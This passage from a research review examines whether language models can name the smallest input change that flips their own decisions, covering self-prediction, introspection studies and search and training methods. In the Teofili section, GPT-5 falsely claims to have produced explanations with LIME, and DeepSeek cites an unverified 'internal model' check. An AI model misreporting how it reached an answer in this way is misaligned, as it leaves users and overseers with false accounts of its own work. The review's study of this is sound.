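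The task also depends on both medical knowledge and the model's knowledge of itself. A model that knows how heparin doses work can edit a question so that the correct answer changes, and its own answer will change too if it calculates correctly. However, good exam results did not guarantee valid counterfactuals. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 82% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for only 10%. MedGemma 27B, a model specialised in medicine, answered 87% correctly and produced valid counterfactuals for 63%.

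### Does a larger model give better answers?

Kalyvas and colleagues call model size the strongest determinant of whether an edit works, but stronger models did not consistently do better in the tabular experiment. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues say that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often than larger ones.

Its own results contradict that remark. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger version of Llama, Gemma and Mistral on six datasets, for 18 comparisons. Under the plain request and in a fresh context, the larger model had higher validity in 12, the smaller in five, and one was a tie. The remark and the exception it mentions would both fit the results if "smaller" and "larger" were swapped, which suggests a writing error. The advantage of size also depends on the model family. The larger Llama did better on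 all six datasets, but the larger Mistral did better on only two.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the range of model sizes tested. The tabular experiment had no small models, and the gains in the film-review study almost disappear among the large ones. The rate of improvement also varies with the set-up. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama's validity rose from 42% to 94% on the film-review sentences Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used, but only from 80% to 82% on the reviews Kalyvas and colleagues used. The figure of twelve points per doubling comes from one set of experiments and is a poor guide to how a much larger model would do.

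Validity also depends on the task. In the study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the four models with at least 24 billion parameters had between 92% and 99% validity on film-review sentences. On the census descriptions, which use the same $50,000 question as the income task in the tabular experiment, validity was 100% for Gemma 27B, 67% for Llama 70B, 53% for Mistral-Small and 34% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Model size does not explain that order, and neither does reasoning before answering, since DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model.

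Models probably score well on film reviews because the words are familiar. Swapping "terrible" for "great" would flip the verdict of almost any competent reader, so a model can succeed with a general command of English. The plain request in the film-review study refers to "the classifier" without telling the model that it is the classifier, yet the largest models still flipped more than 80% of their verdicts. This fits Madsen and colleagues' suggestion that imitating human judgement may be enough. Larger models have learned more about language, which would explain why size helps until a model has learned the relevant words. But a model can't work out from its command of English alone the age or level of education at which its own prediction of somebody's income changes.

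The studies also differ in what they count as small. In the tabular experiment, validity fell sharply only when the models had to stop just past the decision boundary. The film-review prompts also asked for minimal edits, but a model could satisfy them by replacing one word with its opposite, which counts as a small change however far past the boundary it moves the review. Researchers could test this by ranking thirty adjectives from "awful" to "superb" and trying each one in the same review. Running the model on each version would show where its verdict flips. Asking it for the smallest change that flips the verdict would then show whether it picks the first adjective that does so or goes straight to "superb".

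## Why do language models misjudge where their own decisions flip?

To name the smallest change that flips its decision, a language model must decide consistently, tell which of two changes is smaller, and predict what it would decide about an input it has not received. Mayne and colleagues tested all three abilities to find out why models did so badly on decisions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. The models seem to fail mainly at prediction, although the direct evidence for this comes from a single model.

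### Unstable decisions and poor arithmetic

Unstable decisions explain little of the failure, since 91.4% of Llama's invalid answers on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Counting the other 8.6% as valid would raise Llama's validity when asked for the smallest change only from 15% to under 23%. Mayne and colleagues ran this check at a temperature of 1 to maximize variation, and the decisions still varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. The check covers one model on the task with the fewest features, so boundaries may be less stable elsewhere.

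To test whether models can compare distances, the researchers described one house and four others, explained Gower's distance, and asked which of the four was closest to the first. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, the three reasoning models scored between 98.6% and 100%. The other four models, which had to answer without writing out their working, scored between 58% and 72%.

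That weakness may have made the weaker models miss some exact matches, but it can't be the main cause. o3 made no mistakes in comparing houses, yet when it had to find the smallest change, at least half of its answers on every task failed to flip the decision. Gemma was the worst at comparing houses and still had the highest rate of exact matches on income. Bad arithmetic would also produce a different error. If two changes both flip the decision and a model misjudges which is smaller, it will return the larger one, which is still valid.

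The four houses were random, so they usually differed by wide margins. Near ties would have been harder. However, Mayne and colleagues read some of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model typically listed several candidate changes and calculated the distance of each, and the researchers found no errors in the distances they reviewed.

### Reasoning about houses instead of about itself

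In 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces (the model's written reasoning) from the house-price task, DeepSeek never explicitly tried to predict its own decision. It often referred instead to the decision boundary of some other model, which it had no way to examine.

In one trace, DeepSeek had valued a house with 8,000 sq ft, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors at above $1.5 million. It then had to change the house's details so that its own answer would be "below". It reasoned that larger homes tend to be more expensive and that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, then settled on 2,000 sq ft, two bathrooms and two floors. The same reasoning would work equally well for predicting an estate agent's valuation.

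A trace may leave out part of what a model computes, so DeepSeek might have predicted its own decisions without the trace showing it. Mayne and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt that explicitly told the model to propose a revised house and predict what it would decide if given that house in a new conversation. If it predicted a flip, it should try a house closer to the original, and otherwise one further away. After at least five candidates, it should return the closest one that it expected to flip the decision.

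This procedure would work well if the model's predictions were accurate. There are only 20 possible floor areas, so if nothing else changes, a model that halves the range each time can find the switch in at most five predictions. But DeepSeek's validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, about 30 more houses out of 1,600, and the average excess distance of its valid answers grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

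DeepSeek did follow the steps, but its self-predictions were often wrong. In a second trace, the house had 10,000 sq ft, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. DeepSeek compared removing 500 sq ft, a bedroom, a bathroom or a floor, and found that removing 500 sq ft was the smallest change. It then wrote that it would simulate the prediction, but it only listed the revised house's features and concluded from its "internal model" that the price would probably be below $1.5 million.

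This experiment used one model, one task and one prompt, and Mayne and colleagues did not measure how often the self-predictions were right. Their case against self-prediction is based partly on finding little wrong with the other two abilities.

### A threshold known only roughly

An imprecise estimate of the threshold is enough to create a trade-off between validity and size. Suppose a model's verdict on a house switches at 6,000 sq ft, but the model has only a rough estimate of that number. If it has to name any area that flips the verdict, it can add a large margin to be safe. If it has to name the smallest, it must give its best estimate with no margin. When that estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, about half of its answers will be too low and won't flip the verdict.

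This account is an inference from the scores, and Mayne and colleagues did not test it. It also predicts higher validity than they found. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, only two of the 21 combinations of model and task had a validity above 50%, Claude (67%) and GPT-4.1 (52%) on income. Gemma and o3 came just short of 50% on the same task. Validity on house prices averaged 20%, which is what a model would get if its errors followed a bell curve and it aimed 0.84 standard deviations short of the threshold. So the models seem to stop short systematically.

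The limited list of values makes this shortfall more striking. On a continuous scale, a guess almost never hits the threshold exactly, but on a grid it can, and an exact hit counts as valid. If a model hits the threshold with probability *q* and otherwise errs equally often in both directions, its validity is

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2.

On house prices, the models found a closest flip in 12% of cases. Unbiased errors would then give a validity of 56%.

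The inference is weaker when there are several features, though. Suppose a flip requires both 6,000 sq ft and three bathrooms. If a model has an independent 50% chance of falling short on each, it will succeed only a quarter of the time, even though neither guess is biased.

Searching for the smallest change can itself produce answers that are too small to flip the decision, because the search favours candidates whose verdicts the model mispredicts. Suppose a house has 3,000 sq ft and its verdict flips at 6,000. Five candidate areas in between, from 3,500 to 5,500 in steps of 500, are too small. If the model predicts the verdict for each area correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and returns the smallest area it predicts will flip the verdict, it avoids an invalid answer only by rejecting all five. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about two-thirds of its answers would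 be invalid. If all its errors came from a single mistaken threshold, they would not be independent, and the invalid share would again be about half.

The rough-threshold account also fits the sizes of the changes poorly. On house prices, answers to the open request were 96% valid and overshot by 0.36 on average. If the models had the same bell-shaped error under both requests and only aimed at different points, their valid answers to the request for the smallest change should have overshot by about 0.11, but they overshot by 0.03. The calculation is rough because it treats changes to four features as movement along a single line, but the gap suggests that the models don't use one estimate of the boundary and add or remove a margin. Separate crude rules for the two requests would fit the sizes better.

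A direct test would be to ask a model, in separate conversations, to predict its decision on every house in the dataset, without mentioning counterfactuals. These predictions would show where the model expects its decision boundary to be. If the predicted boundary matched the real one, the fault would lie in how the model searches for a small change. If not, researchers could measure whether the errors tend to go in one direction.

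### What training rewards

Mayne and colleagues think poor self-prediction is unsurprising. Models first learn to predict text, which mostly teaches them about the outside world. Later training rewards them for good answers, but common methods never reward them for correctly predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. The researchers say this is also true of the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which strengthens whatever led a model to solve problems successfully. They conclude that "there is no optimisation pressure to develop a self-model" and that accurate self-prediction probably needs new training objectives. They leave open whether the failure is a fundamental limitation.

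Text from the internet contains many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts. A commenter in the discussion of *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* argues that learning to predict such text trains a model in acting rather than introspection, because the model learns what a person would say. DeepSeek's appeal to its "internal model" could be an example. It sounds as if DeepSeek had checked, but the verdict that followed was still unreliable.

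The argument from training is plausible but not conclusive, because models do acquire abilities that nobody rewarded directly. Long reinforcement learning might encourage some self-knowledge as a by-product, since a model that can predict which steps it is likely to get wrong can double-check them and finish more tasks. So far there is little sign of this. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the opening instructions that normally tell them. They could identify their model family, but not their version or whether they were one of the family's small or large models. They were also bad at estimating their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, gave similar estimates of their scores on an index combining many benchmarks.

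Giving the models web access and tools to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Variengien suspects that the models' self-descriptions come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour in training. These quick experiments covered names and abilities, not decisions on particular inputs.

Training for self-knowledge can teach models something about their own behaviour, but not always what the researchers wanted. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it tracked how consistently they would pick the same option, whether or not that option was right.

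That result is disappointing for anyone who wants models to notice their mistakes, but it may be more useful for locating a decision boundary. Llama's decisions on income wavered only near its boundary, so a model that could detect such wavering for an imagined person would have evidence that the boundary was close. This is speculative, because the models in the study judged questions they were given, while a model writing a counterfactual also has to invent the input.

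### Whether models know anything special about themselves

A model can predict its verdict on the largest house from general knowledge, but the exact point where the verdict switches varies from model to model. To find that point, a model needs either a record of its earlier decisions or privileged access, which is information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access.

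Much of the dispute goes back to an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models about replies the models had not given, such as the second character of their answer to a given prompt. Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new datasets.

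Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. If the examples were their only source of knowledge, the two models should have predicted Llama about equally well. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so extra examples did not close the gap.

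In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 replies from Claude. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model makes these predictions by simulating itself. For example, when asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then give the "u".

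This is the most relevant positive result for decision boundaries, because a verdict on a house is also a short answer to a hypothetical prompt, so a model might be able to simulate it in the same way. But the ability appeared only after training, and average accuracy still stayed below 50%. It disappeared when the model had to predict a property of a longer reply, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write. To find a minimal change, a model also has to predict correctly both that the change it proposes would flip the decision and that the smaller ones it rejects would not.

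One of the negative results comes from a task even closer to counterfactual explanation. Binder and colleagues had models predict whether a hint, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", would make a model switch its answer, which means predicting whether a change to the input would flip the decision. Llama predicted its own switching with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's switching with 76.5% accuracy, so Llama showed no advantage in predicting itself.

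*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for the positive results. One model may predict itself better than another because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies, without any introspection. This matters for theories of machine minds, but hardly at all to a clinician who wants to know the blood pressure at which a rating changes, because a correct answer is just as useful without introspection.

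Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). A process counts only if it gives a model more reliable information about its internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. The researchers asked models to judge the temperature used to generate their own text, and the models did no better than chance or than other models judging the same text. But temperature is a setting outside the network, so a model could not know it and still know how it would price a house.

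### Detecting injected concepts

Many recent claims about introspection concern a different ability. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept, though Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

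Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for evidence of introspection. The model must not be able to pass the test using clues in the input, and it must represent its own internal states rather than just use them. Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because altering the model's activations leaves no clue in the text. But a model might pass by detecting that something is unusual, without identifying the cause as a change to its activations.

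To find out, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the text, by adding a line that told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as insertions too. Even when given a separate option for altered text, the models couldn't distinguish it from insertions.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers computed the labels so that they were no longer linked to the text's meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

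This first condition applies directly to counterfactual explanations. A valid edit to a film review, or a jump to the largest house, can come entirely from clues in the input, so it isn't evidence of privileged access. The second condition matters much less here, because a model could find its decision boundary by simulating itself accurately. Such a simulation would satisfy the first condition but not the second, and Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's results are compatible with a model simulating itself.

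The evidence on whether models can detect injected concepts is still mixed. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied any insertion in its replies, though its internal activations showed clear signs of detection. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, a review published in December, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection and generally undermine the case for it. He thinks a definitive answer is out of reach for now, partly because outsiders can't directly test the most promising models.

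Resolving that dispute would not show whether models can predict where their own decisions flip. A model could detect a foreign pattern in its activations without being able to predict which blood pressure would change its rating, and the reverse is also possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied a task much closer to counterfactual explanation, predicting how edits to a prompt change a model's behaviour. It found no sign of privileged access, since a second model with the same training data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

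## Can search or training make the answers both valid and small?

A program that can run the model on changed inputs doesn't need the model to predict its own decisions. Suppose the model prices the invented 3,000 sq ft house below $1.5 million, and a run shows that 10,000 sq ft would flip that decision. Areas come in steps of 500 sq ft, so the smallest area that flips it is one of 14 values. The program tries an area near the middle, keeps the half that contains the switch, and repeats until one value is left.

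| Run | Area tried | Verdict | The switch lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 sq ft | Above | 3,000 and 6,500 |
| 2 | 4,500 sq ft | Below | 4,500 and 6,500 |
| 3 | 5,500 sq ft | Below | 5,500 and 6,500 |
| 4 | 6,000 sq ft | Above | 5,500 and 6,000 |

Four runs are always enough, because four yes/no results can distinguish 16 possibilities. DeepSeek was asked to do something similar using predictions instead of runs, and failed because the predictions were often wrong.

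The method assumes that the decision switches only once between the original input and the valid answer. Suppose a model predicts a high income at ages 30 to 35 and again from 55 up, and the program starts with a 20-year-old and a valid answer of 60. The midpoint, 40, doesn't flip the decision, so the program discards all lower ages and ends at 55. That answer is valid, but it changes the age by 25 years more than necessary.

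The program also finds only the smallest change along the path it searches. On Gower's distance, going from 3,000 to 6,000 sq ft is a change of 0.079, while adding a bedroom is a change of 0.063. If the extra bedroom also flips the verdict, a search that varies only the area will miss this smaller change. For this house, only 16 houses are closer to the original than the one with 6,000 sq ft, and the search has already tried two of them. Another 14 runs would show whether 6,000 is minimal, compared with 1,600 runs for the full map. With dozens of features, there can be far too many closer inputs to check.

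A search can start from the model's own answer, even if that answer is just the largest house in the dataset. A program could move that house's floors, bathrooms, bedrooms and area back towards their original values, one feature at a time, in at most ten runs. But the result depends on the order. Starting with the area might leave a small house with two extra bathrooms, which is a larger change than the extra 3,000 sq ft.

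### Asking again until the text flips

A search through text can't work by halving a number, so it needs something to propose the edits. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) use a language model. Their program, iFlip, prompts the model for an edit, runs a classifier on the result, and prompts again if the label hasn't changed, up to five times. Each new prompt includes feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of the words that influenced it most, or the language model's written criticism of its last attempt.

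In the main experiments, the language model explains decisions made by BERT, a much smaller text classifier. The same loop would work for a model's own decisions if the program ran each edit in a fresh context.

The table compares iFlip, using Llama 3.3 70B and written criticism, with an earlier method that makes a single plain request to the same model. Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the original and edited texts.

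| Task | Validity, one request | Validity, iFlip | Similarity, one request | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News topics | 42% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the first | 40% | 57% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the second | 53% | 68% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues report that, averaged across all their experiments, validity rose by 78.8% relative to three earlier methods, while similarity to the original text fell by 4.95%. The average doesn't reflect the results on news articles, where Llama more than doubled its validity by rewriting much more of the text. Llama's edits became both more valid and closer to the original only on film reviews.

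Much of the gain seems to come from trying again. With OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the single request changed 31% of news topics. Repeated requests without feedback changed 74%, and the best kind of feedback raised this to 80%. Feedback that listed randomly chosen words as "important" did almost as well, at 79%. The single request used a different prompt, so the 31% and 74% aren't strictly comparable, but the random list is a fair test of how much the content of the feedback matters. Feedback can also be slow. The news experiment took 7.3 hours with confidence scores and 17.9 hours with written criticism.

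iFlip stops at the first edit that flips the label and never tries to shrink it. When the researchers let it continue, later rounds often undid the flip. With confidence scores as feedback, OLMo's validity on edits to the first sentence of a pair fell from 66% to 34%. Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping early is essential. Another solution would be to save the last valid edit, ask for a smaller one, and replace the saved edit only if the smaller one also flips the label. Validity could then never fall, though every attempt would cost another run.

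Even a successful search shows only that the edits work on the model it tested. Wang and colleagues tried the edits Llama had written for BERT on RoBERTa, a similar classifier. On news topics, 78% of them changed RoBERTa's label, compared with 90% for BERT.

### Letting the model's explanation narrow the search

Running a large language model hundreds of times to explain one decision takes a lot of computation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, reduce the computation by using the model's own explanation to decide where to search for a change that flips the decision. Entity resolution is the task of judging whether two records describe the same thing. In one example, a model classifies a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 as different cameras, and changing "D850" to "D750" would flip that decision.

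In tests on ten datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B had average validity ranging from 63% to 81% when they wrote counterfactuals by changing whole fields, such as a product's name. Search programs reached 82% to 100%. One of them was CERTA, whose counterfactuals were always valid. It finds a third record that gets the opposite decision and copies its values into the original, field by field, until the decision flips. Copying every field would make the original identical to the third record, so the decision must flip at some point.

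The hybrid method, Ellmer, works as follows:

1. Ask the model in three different ways which features mattered most to its decision.
2. Keep the features that come up most often, by default half the fields or five individual words.
3. Add more features if the model's importance scores for this set are too low in total.
4. Run a search program such as CERTA on those features only.

Ellmer was also valid every time when it used CERTA as the search program. The abstract reports an up to tenfold saving, while the results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens (the word pieces that a model processes). An unreliable explanation can still be a useful first guess because the search tests it.

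Teofili and colleagues did not measure the size of the edits, so their results don't show whether Ellmer's answers are small. They may not be, because Ellmer may never test the smallest change if it involves a feature missing from the model's response. Copying a whole field from another record can also move the input far past the decision boundary.

The gap between search and self-explanation grew on a dataset with 105 fields per record. The models' own counterfactuals were valid substantially less often, while the search programs did about as well as on the other datasets. This supports what Mayne and colleagues expected, that models which do poorly with four features will do worse with dozens.

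Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their explanations. GPT-5's replies usually described the explanations as the output of LIME, a method that tests many altered inputs, and gave the formulas. Other replies labelled the numbers "illustrative placeholders". None of the three models had run such a method, so a user can't rely on a model's statement that it searched.

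### Training on constructed edits

Search has to start again for every question and requires permission to run the model many times. Training takes a lot of compute up front, but afterwards the model can answer immediately. Correct answers to train on are hard to find because they depend on the model's own decisions.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) trains two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on automatically constructed answers. For a tweet such as "I hate waking up early", a program blanks out each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the model's label falls. It then asks the model to fill the most influential blank with a word that suits the second most likely label, which might turn "hate" into "love". Each model's training set combined 50,000 of these answers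 with 10,000 of the model's original training examples, so that it wouldn't lose other skills.

The table shows the share of one-word edits that flipped the model's decision before and after training.

| Model | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 17% → 24% | 8% → 17% | 9% → 25% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Validity rose in five of the six comparisons. Training on the correct labels for the same tasks did not produce these gains, so they seem to come from the explanations. In a check on 1,000 tweets, only 33% of the constructed examples for the smaller model and 44% of those for the larger one flipped the decision. Doi and colleagues scored only answers that followed the instructions, including the limit of one changed word.

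That limit makes the edits sparse but not minimal. The prompt for a replacement specifies a word that makes the other label "very likely", which favours "love" over a milder word, so the model learns from the training examples to make larger changes than needed.

### Rewarding a model for naming what mattered

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, only a score for whatever the model writes. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or hint into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides that Jordan wants to be helpful. When they add "secretly", the model decides that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second decision should mention the secrecy.

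The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. To score a trained model, Cheah and colleagues calculate the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether the explanation mentions the insertion and whether the insertion changed the decision. Half the insertions in the data changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentions them scores zero. If a model mentions half of them, a correlation of 0.66 means it is right about 83% of the time.

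Before training, the correlations were close to zero. After reinforcement learning on inserted words, they rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they rose to 0.66 and 0.61. Supervised training on yes/no questions also taught the models to detect which words mattered, but when asked to explain their decisions, they often still wrote that the word had no effect. (The paper gives identical scores on hints for supervised training and reinforcement learning, which may be a copying error.)

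The researchers also checked for ways of earning the reward without explaining better. A model could copy large parts of the question to be sure of mentioning the insertion, but the overlap between question and explanation did not rise significantly when the model correctly mentioned an influential insertion. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. Shorter explanations give the reader less information, but Cheah and colleagues interpret the change as caution, since a short explanation is also less likely to mention something irrelevant by accident.

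A more serious problem is that Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered before training began. Training may change the model's decisions, which would make some of the labels wrong. The scores could rise partly because the decisions drift towards the old labels. The researchers acknowledge this but do not measure the drift, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the original model's decisions or the trained model's.

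Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem directly. They trained Qwen3 8B to say whether its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were absent. The training minimises

error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour,

where the second term measures how far the model's probabilities for its ordinary answers have moved. The labels came from the original model throughout. Even so, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Where the two differed, the explanations agreed with the new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% on refusals of requests.

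Without the drift term (λ = 0), the effect disappeared. The model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better. Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from one exam question to another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the drift term. The answer and the explanation seem to share part of their computation. If this also holds for numerical thresholds, a developer could train a model to explain its decision boundary without remeasuring it after every training step.

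### Testing edits to real conversations

Most of these experiments use a single planted cue, and success on them may not carry over to ordinary inputs. *Would this change your answer?* cites a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that trains a model's written reasoning to acknowledge a hint only when the hint mattered. The method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

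To get more varied data, the researchers built a pipeline called CHIVE. It has four stages:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Let an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, rerun the model each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
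4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies. An investigation like this costs about one to two dollars.

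The first use of the data was to test tools that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in plain language, and the third breaks them into labelled features. The score is the chance that Opus assigns a higher probability to a random edit that changes the behaviour than to a random edit that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

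For Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The researchers tried other settings and had Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts overnight, but found no benefit. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, the tool that produces descriptions lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the written descriptions stated the causal link for only three. In another case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel and chose "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations referred to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. These tools had worked in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide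 an odd habit. A planted habit produces activations that don't fit the prompt, whereas the causes here were in the prompt itself.

The second use was to train Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 yes/no questions, respectively, about whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new conversations, including ones from a different source, and came within 0.03 of Opus on the same score. The larger model produced its training data by investigating its own behaviour, so it had no stronger model to copy from.

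The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3 8B answered yes to nearly every question about whether a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

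Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific edits that often didn't have the claimed effect. Teaching a model to judge a proposed change seems easier than teaching it to propose one, which is what a counterfactual explanation requires.

The test that found no sign of privileged access used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was trained on 23,944 questions about itself and the same number about the other. Belinda Li and colleagues had found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, but in a narrower setting that used planted hints. The CHIVE researchers suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that varied data teach a model so much about general patterns of behaviour that any private knowledge would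 show up only with more training.

The choice of questions matters more for minimality. CHIVE counts an edit as effective if it changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15 points. It leaves out edits in between, which keeps the labels reliable but probably excludes edits that land close to a decision boundary. A model could answer all the remaining questions correctly without being able to tell whether 5,500 or 6,000 sq ft flips its verdict.

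### Rewarding the smallest change

None of these training methods rewards a model for finding a smaller change that still works. Doi and colleagues keep edits short by allowing only one word, and most of the other methods train a yes/no judgement about a change or cue that the researchers supply. A model could use accurate judgements to search for a small change without running itself on each candidate, but they would have to be accurate close to the decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues argued that self-prediction probably needs new training objectives, but they do not appear to have published a training experiment.

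The obvious reward would be 1 minus the excess distance for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. For the 3,000 sq ft house, the minimal answer of 6,000 would score 1, and 5,500 would score 0. But 10,000 sq ft with nothing else changed has an excess of only 0.105, so it would score 0.895. A model with a 50% chance of answering exactly 6,000, and otherwise falling short, would get a higher average reward by always answering 10,000. Aiming for 6,000 becomes better only if the reward multiplies the excess distance by more than about 4.75. Whoever designs the reward therefore has to choose how to weigh validity against distance, just as Wachter and colleagues had to choose λ.

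Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, use a reward that suggests a way around this. They first trained a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, but told it that probability for only half of them. It learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for the other coins without being able to state their probabilities accurately. They then rewarded it for stating a probability *p* that fitted its own flips. For *h* heads in *n* flips, the reward is

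*h* log *p* + (*n* − *h*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = *h*/*n*. With seven heads in ten flips, a stated probability of 0.7 earns −6.1 (using natural logarithms), 0.5 earns −6.9 and 0.9 earns −7.6. The reward falls gradually as the stated number moves away from the truth in either direction.

The researchers trained the model on 40 coins this way and tested it on ten others. The fit between its stated probabilities and its own flips, measured by R² (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that was given the true probabilities of 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same test. So a model can learn from its behaviour alone to report a number that governs that behaviour, at least for something as simple as a coin.

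A similar reward could work for thresholds. The model would state the area at which its verdict flips, and a program would use that number to predict the model's verdicts on the 20 possible areas and count the correct predictions. If the true switch is at 6,000 sq ft, an answer of 6,000 would score 20, 5,500 would score 19, 3,500 would score 15 and 10,000 would score 12. Overshooting would no longer be safe, and a near miss would lose little reward. This method is untested, and it covers only one feature at a time. With several features, the boundary is a surface that a single number can't describe.

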